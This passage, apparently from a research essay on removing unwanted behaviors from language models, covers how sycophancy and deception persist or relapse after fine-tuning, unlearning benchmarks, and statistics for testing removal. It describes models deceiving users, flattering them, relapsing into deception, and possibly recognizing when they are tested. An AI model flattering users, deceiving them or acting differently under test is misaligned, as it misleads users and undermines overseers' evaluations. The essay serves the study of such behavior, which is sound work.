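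$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

If each response either has the trait or lacks it, and a share $f$ of responses have it, the covariance equals $f(1-f)$ times the difference in average $\omega$ between the two groups. For the same difference, a trait found in 50% of responses changes about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%. Because $f(1-f)$ has the same value at 99% as at 1%, removing a nearly universal behavior is as slow as inducing a very rare one.

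The covariance also changes traits that are not rewarded themselves. In that study, the researchers kept the rewards identical and changed only which responses had the trait, and the trait changed differently during training. A behavior may therefore persist because it tends to occur alongside something the training rewards.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence from full-scale training. The model's developers used each behavior's starting rate (how often it occurred before reinforcement learning) and its advantage under the reward to predict how it would change during training. A related equation, fitted on a single run, predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. These predictions were good, but the developers did not test the effect of varying the starting rate alone. He and colleagues came closer to such a test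 when they found that a short round of fine-tuning on good answers made reinforcement learning work better on Qwen3 4B, although fine-tuning changes more than the starting rate.

Supervised fine-tuning supplies its own examples, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare behavior to appear, but starting rates still affect how its results look. Raising a misbehavior from 0.1% to 20% of answers takes a change of 5.5 in the logit. Lowering it to 1%, which most readers would call near zero, takes a change of only 3.2. This may be part of why realignment looks easy, since the logit at 1% is still well above its original level. A cue from the bad data could then make the misbehavior noticeable again, as happened in the models with conditional misalignment.

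Askin and colleagues' explanation is that earlier safety training gave good behavior a head start. This is plausible but untested, because all the models in which they compared induction with removal had received such training. Testing it would require repeating the comparison on models with different amounts of safety training.

### A correction on top of the old behavior

Fine-tuning might leave the unwanted behavior in place and add a correction that cancels it. Tang and Khanna use the gradient rule to explain why such an edit is fragile. Let $L$ be the loss on honest answers, and $g_D$ the gradient of the loss on deceptive ones. An attacker's training step, $\theta \to \theta - \eta\,g_D$, changes the honest loss by about

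$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L(\theta),\, g_D \rangle.$$

The two gradients point in opposite directions on the forget examples, because making the honest answer to a prompt more likely makes the deceptive one less likely. Their inner product is then negative, so the honest loss rises. The overlap that spread removal to new prompts also spreads the relapse to them. In the toy case, retraining only the similar wrong guess back to a logit of 2 raises agreement on the original wrong guess from 2% to 46%.

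But the toy model doesn't explain why a removed behavior would come back more easily than a new one can be taught, and the deceptive models relapsed more readily than the original models learned to give in on questions they had resisted. This suggests that the edit left something behind. It could be the late-layer shift in the deceptive models' hidden states, but the evidence so far is only correlational, because the researchers observed the shift without undoing it.

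In a causal test on unlearned facts, Xiang and colleagues subtracted the average shift that unlearning had produced in the model's hidden states. Much of the lost knowledge returned without any training, so at least some unlearning works by adding a correction that can be removed.

A shallow edit can still affect many prompts and tasks, so wide spread is poor evidence that a removal is deep. If a model represents many kinds of pressure in a similar way, one late correction can cancel the effect of all of them, including kinds not in the forget set. Distillation on lies told in a role also removed most of QwQ's sycophantic deception, which might be an example of this.

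## How should a claim that removal generalizes be tested?

A test with only one kind of question can make unlearning look complete when it is not. Peleg and colleagues call unlearning an asymmetric generalization problem, and their benchmark tests for both under-forgetting and over-forgetting.

### A stricter test for facts

The SUITE benchmark covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. For each topic, the researchers collected 25 facts and asked about each fact directly, in reverse and indirectly, with 15 variants of each question. Different language models wrote the variants for training and for testing, so a method could not succeed by learning one model's style. The indirect questions appear only in the test.

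The retain questions lie at 16 levels of distance from the target. The nearest concern other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. More distant ones cover the Columbia disaster, then other accidents and missions. The five most distant levels appear only in the test. SUITE also has questions that only look like the target. Some share its form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, and others share a word, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep.

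For comparison, the researchers reconstructed an older benchmark, in which all questions about the target are direct and the retention questions are paraphrases of the training questions. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with six methods on each kind of data. The table shows, for four of the methods, the share of Challenger facts that still appeared in at least one of the model's answers.

| Method | Older data, older test | Older data, SUITE test | SUITE data, SUITE test |
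|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ (the researchers' own) | 0% | 4% | 0% |

SUITE recovered nearly all of the facts after unlearning with NPO and RMU, though most had seemed to be gone on the older test. The older test of retention was also misleading. NPO raised accuracy on its retain questions from 28% to 77% because the model had trained on them, but accuracy on new questions about similar topics fell from 36% to 21%. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle itself, and the six unlearned models answered between 0% and 16%.

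Training on SUITE's data made forgetting more complete with every method except RMU. Part of the gain comes from wider coverage rather than better generalization, because SUITE's training data include reverse questions. With NPO, the share of facts revealed by reverse questions fell from 92% to zero, while the share revealed by direct and indirect questions together fell only from 28% to 12%. This comparison used one small model and one topic, with so few facts that each counts for four percentage points.

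### A test plan for sycophancy

The same design can test the removal of a behavior. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from endorsing false claims just because the user believes them. The forget set could contain 500 history and science questions, each with a wrong guess from the user, with the guesses phrased in 50 different ways. The retain set would contain right guesses phrased in the same ways, along with ordinary system prompts. The developer would then test the model on inputs that differ from the training data in one respect at a time.

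| What changes | Example of a held-out prompt |
|---|---|
| Question | A wrong guess about geography, in a trained wording |
| Wording | A wrong guess in phrases that a different person or model wrote |
| Trigger | The user doubts a right answer, hopes for a certain answer or gives a flawed argument |
| Format | The same guess in French, or in a multiple-choice question |
| Task | The user has misdiagnosed a software bug or is proud of a bad manuscript |
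| Tools | The user asks an agent to edit a file on the basis of a false belief |

After these tests, the developer should change several things at once, because real conversations differ from the training prompts in several ways at once. The developer could also train a second model on expressions of doubt and test it on stated guesses, since the two seem to rely on different mechanisms. For the test in the last row, the developer should also check whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

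Pruning experiments by Shapira and colleagues show why the plan has to vary tasks as well as wordings. They used a few wordings of a user's suggestion or doubt to choose which weights to remove, then tested Llama 3.1 8B on new wordings, a new set of questions and new kinds of pressure. With the original wordings, the model gave in on 57% of questions before pruning and 38% after. When the user argued for the wrong answer, pruning lowered the rate from 90% to 55%. The proportional reduction was between 29% and 43% across all conditions, so the reduction carried over almost fully.

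Yet the pruned model still praised users' work about as often as before (50% of the time, compared with 49%), and its agreement with users on open-ended personal questions barely changed. A developer who tested only quiz questions could have concluded that sycophancy in general had declined by a third. Shapira and colleagues also removed the same number of similar weights at random, which changed almost nothing. An unlearning experiment needs a similar control, such as further training on the model's own neutral answers.

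### Which benign neighbors to check

The most useful benign prompts differ from a forget example in one respect. For example, the user might make a right guess instead of a wrong one, cite a reliable document, doubt an answer that really is wrong, or ask for gentle feedback. Some of these kinds of prompts should be left out of the retain set, to test whether the protection it provides also extends to kinds it doesn't include.

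*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on both sides of 25 topics after adding a vector to the model's hidden states to reduce agreement. A test of false claims alone would have shown no harm, because the model already rejected claims such as "the Earth is flat" more than 94% of the time. But its agreement with true claims, such as "the Earth is round", fell by 20%. Testing both sides also prevents a consistent preference from being mistaken for flattery. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which looks like flattery, but it usually disagreed with users who preferred movies.

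A test should also check whether the model still corrects its mistakes when shown evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which the model gave in fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence fell by 49 to 54 points. When the researchers trained four models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence, the two skills failed to improve together in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

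A developer should report results separately for questions the original model can answer on its own, because rejecting a correct guess is clearly damage only on those questions.

### What the percentages mean

Suppose the behavior falls from 70% to 5% on trained prompts and from 60% to 40% on unseen ones. The proportional reductions are

$$\frac{70 - 5}{70} = 93\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{60 - 40}{60} = 33\%,$$

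so only about a third of the reduction carried over. An average over both kinds of prompt would hide this. With equal numbers of each, the behavior falls from 65% to 22.5%, a reduction of 65%.

The precision of these figures depends on the number of prompts. With 100 unseen prompts for each model, the drop from 60% to 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the true drop could be from 6 to 34 points. With 400 prompts for each model, the margin is about 7 points. Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces it further.

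A result of zero also leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result cannot rule out at the usual confidence level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, 100 trials without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The developer needs 299 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%, and nearly 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

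These trials must also use independently chosen wordings, because a thousand questions in one wording provide little evidence about others. If a developer tries ten randomly chosen wordings and none triggers the behavior, as many as 26% of all such wordings could still trigger it.

Selecting the test prompts can also create an apparent improvement. Developers often keep only the prompts on which the original model showed the unwanted behavior. If the model shows the behavior half the time on some prompt, one occurrence is enough for that prompt to be kept, but even without unlearning, the behavior will be absent from about half of later attempts. Developers should therefore run the original model again on the selected prompts and use the second result as the baseline.

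### Judge errors and broken answers

Most studies use a language model to judge the answers, and its errors affect the measured rates. Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers that the judge flags as sycophantic, $q_1$ the share of truly sycophantic answers it flags, and $q_0$ the share of honest answers it correctly passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

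$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If a judge with $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.95$ flags 5% of answers, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. If it flags 40%, the corrected rate is 41%.

To use the correction, people have to label a sample of answers, ideally from each model separately, because an unlearned model may flatter more subtly than the original did. If the judge catches only half of the flattering answers, a true rate of 20% will look like 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates become unstable when the labeled sample is small, and that diagnostics can reveal an unreliable comparison but not fix it.

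A judge can be good at one task and poor at another. Peleg and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on only 4 of 278 decisions about whether an answer was gibberish. But when it compared two answers to choose the better one, swapping their order produced conflicting verdicts in 55% of cases, excluding those it called a tie both times. The researchers therefore counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

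Gibberish answers can be mistaken for successful unlearning because they contain neither the facts to be forgotten nor flattery. After Llama 3.2 3B had unlearned all four SUITE topics, 84% of its answers to forget questions were gibberish with gradient ascent and 25% with NPO. A test of sycophancy should therefore separate answers in which the model gives in, answers honestly, or does neither. Removal has worked only if the share of honest answers rises.

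The space allowed for an answer can also change the result. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then objected to every answer without giving a reason. With at most 96 tokens to reply, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%. For a model with initial accuracy $a$, correction rate $c$ and rate of abandoning right answers $k$, the objection changes accuracy by

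$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,c - a\,k.$$

The objections lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.3 points when its replies were short and raised it by 5.7 points when they were long. Another model, OLMo 2 7B, never changed its answer when it had to choose a letter immediately, but it changed 20% of its correct answers when it could reply at length. A test that allows no reasoning could therefore miss sycophancy that appears in ordinary use.

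### Repeating the experiment

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Researchers often repeat the unlearning with several seeds but always start from the same trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why this can be inadequate. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ be the variance in results that comes from the original training and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance that comes from the unlearning. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the average result has variance

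$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Increasing $J$ reduces only the second term. In their experiments on image classifiers, the two variances for the UNSIR method averaged about 39 and 23 squared percentage points. With these variances, ten unlearning runs on a single trained model would give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten trained models would give 2.5. Several other methods varied much less and one varied far more, so the number of runs a developer needs depends on the method.

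Unlearning results in language models can also vary between runs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning on Qwen2.5 1.5B with four seeds and found that the differences between runs grew with the number of unlearning steps.

A developer can repeat the unlearning on several different models and with different samples of the forget set, since training a large model from scratch ten times to see how its sycophancy varies is impractical. If fine-tuning created the behavior, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning as well.

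### Searching for side effects nobody predicted

No list of benign neighbors is complete. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for changes that such a list would miss. Its program gives the original and edited models the same prompts, grouped by subject. A language model reads 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then uses the description to guess which model wrote each new answer. The program keeps the description only if the guesses beat chance after a correction for testing many descriptions.

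The researchers checked the method by instructing a model to adopt each of 36 personas and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one description identified the persona.

They then audited a version of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. None of the 135 descriptions based on statements about personality and values passed, but an average of ten of the 50 based on unfinished Wikipedia sentences did. The edited model more often left blanks, stated wrong facts or gave vague and invented details. The differences were small. The scores would correctly rank a pair of answers, one from each model, about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

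The Harry Potter edit removed knowledge rather than a behavior, but the same search would work for either. The search can find only what its prompts bring out. None of the prompt collections used system prompts, so this audit would probably have missed the damage in Tang and Khanna's distilled models, which revealed secrets from their system prompts. Pope and colleagues also note that the program examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. An audit for sycophancy should include system prompts, long conversations and tools.

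### A fair comparison of removal and induction

A fair comparison would test both removal and induction on the same model, using a grid like the one Askin and colleagues built. Researchers would set the pressure in each cell so that the model shows the behavior about half the time, which leaves equal room for the rate to rise or fall.

One model would write a sycophantic answer and an honest answer to every prompt, similar in length and style. The researchers would train one copy of the model on the sycophantic answers from a single cell, and another on the honest answers to the same prompts. Both copies would be trained with the same number of examples, the same loss and no retain set. They would train a third copy on ordinary answers without any pressure, to show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

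The measure of transfer should treat increases and decreases alike, and percentages do not. A rise from 10% to 50% is a fivefold increase, while a fall from 90% to 50% is a reduction of 44%, although the two changes mirror each other. On the logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, both are changes of 2.2. With $b$ for the rate before training and $a$ for the rate after, transfer to an untrained cell is

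$$T = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{untrained}}) - \operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{untrained}})}{\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{trained}}) - \operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{trained}})}.$$

In the earlier example, where the behavior fell from 70% to 5% and from 60% to 40%, $T$ is 0.21. $T$ divides by the change in the trained cell because the same number of examples may move the model further in one direction than in the other. Training should stop before the rates get close to 0% or 100%, where a few answers can change the logit greatly.

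The experiment takes 108 training runs, since it has 12 cells, three kinds of training and three seeds. If each trained model answers 400 prompts in every cell, the experiment produces about 520,000 answers, which is feasible for small models.

If spread depends only on how much prompts overlap inside the model, $T$ should be about the same in both directions. If removal spreads further, researchers could repeat the experiment on successive stages of OLMo's training to test whether earlier safety training is the reason. If it is, the difference should be small at early stages and larger at later ones.
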